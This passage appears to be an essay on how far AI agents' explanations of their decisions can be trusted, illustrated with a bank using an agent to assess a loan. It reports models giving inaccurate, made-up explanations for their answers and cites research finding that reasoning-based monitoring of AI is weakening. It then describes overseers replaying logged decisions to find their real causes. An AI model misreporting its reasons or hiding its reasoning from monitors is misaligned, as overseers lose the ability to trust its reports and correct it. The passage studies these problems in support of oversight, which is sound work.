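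Models often fail such tests. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that changed their answers because someone had reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order. Others received the correct answer as a hint and made up a derivation for it.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions where the prompt could conflict with what the model had learned. The models gave much the same explanations whichever way they decided, with explanations of opposite decisions about 96% as similar to each other as explanations of the same decision. The models' confidence ratings were slightly more informative than the explanations, but their correlation with whether the model knew the fact was only 0.13.

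Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and another in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. So an agent's written working on a complicated cash-flow forecast may be good evidence of how it reached the figure. A paragraph on why the shop owner seems trustworthy is weaker evidence, because the agent could have reached the same view without writing anything.

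Models now need less written reasoning to solve problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without any written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute's paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It also reports that some training can increase a model's control over what it writes in that reasoning.

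Training might also help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models got better at this, even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

### Logging a decision and running it again

An overseer that can rerun an agent's decision does not have to rely on the agent's own account of its reasons. Karvonen and colleagues' method does this automatically. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce. When an AI investigator renamed "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses made the mistake, so the original names had misled the model. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2.

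A bank could investigate a loan in the same way. Suppose an agent has read the hardware shop's accounts and telephoned three suppliers, and the bank has logged everything it read and heard. The overseer runs the agent 30 times on this log, and it recommends the loan 27 times. When the overseer removes the wholesaler's call, the agent recommends the loan in 8 of 30 runs. The overseer then knows that the call mattered, whatever the agent wrote about its reasons, and can ask the wholesaler for the invoice. The overseer could also change the owner's name or home town. If that changed the recommendation, it would be evidence of bias.

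Nobody can do this with a loan officer, because he cannot judge the owner again as though he had never heard about the wholesaler. If the bank asked what he would have thought without knowing that, he would be guessing.

Replay could also test whether soft information improves predictions of repayment. The bank could take several hundred old loans with known results, have the agent predict repayment twice for each, once with the suppliers' calls and once without, and compare the accuracy. With a human officer, a bank has to infer the effect of soft information by comparing borrowers with matching files. The test would be valid only if the agent had not learned the results in training, and it would cover only borrowers whom the bank had approved.

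The bank has to plan for replay by keeping the same version of the model, any notes the agent had stored from earlier cases, and recordings of the calls, since a summary would leave out the supplier's tone. Replay works best when one or two inputs determined the decision. If the agent relied on hundreds of small clues, removing any one of them might not change the outcome.

Finding the cause of a recommendation also does not show that it was a good reason. Suppose an agent has learned from thousands of recorded calls which borrowers tend to be evasive. Replay might show that it lowered its estimate because the shop owner paused before answering a question about her debts, but not why that pause counted against her when a similar pause from another borrower did not. The agent may be unable to explain this any better than the officer can explain his impression of her, because the skill lies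 in millions of numbers set during training and not in anything the bank logged. The bank would have to judge that skill by how well the agent's predictions turned out.
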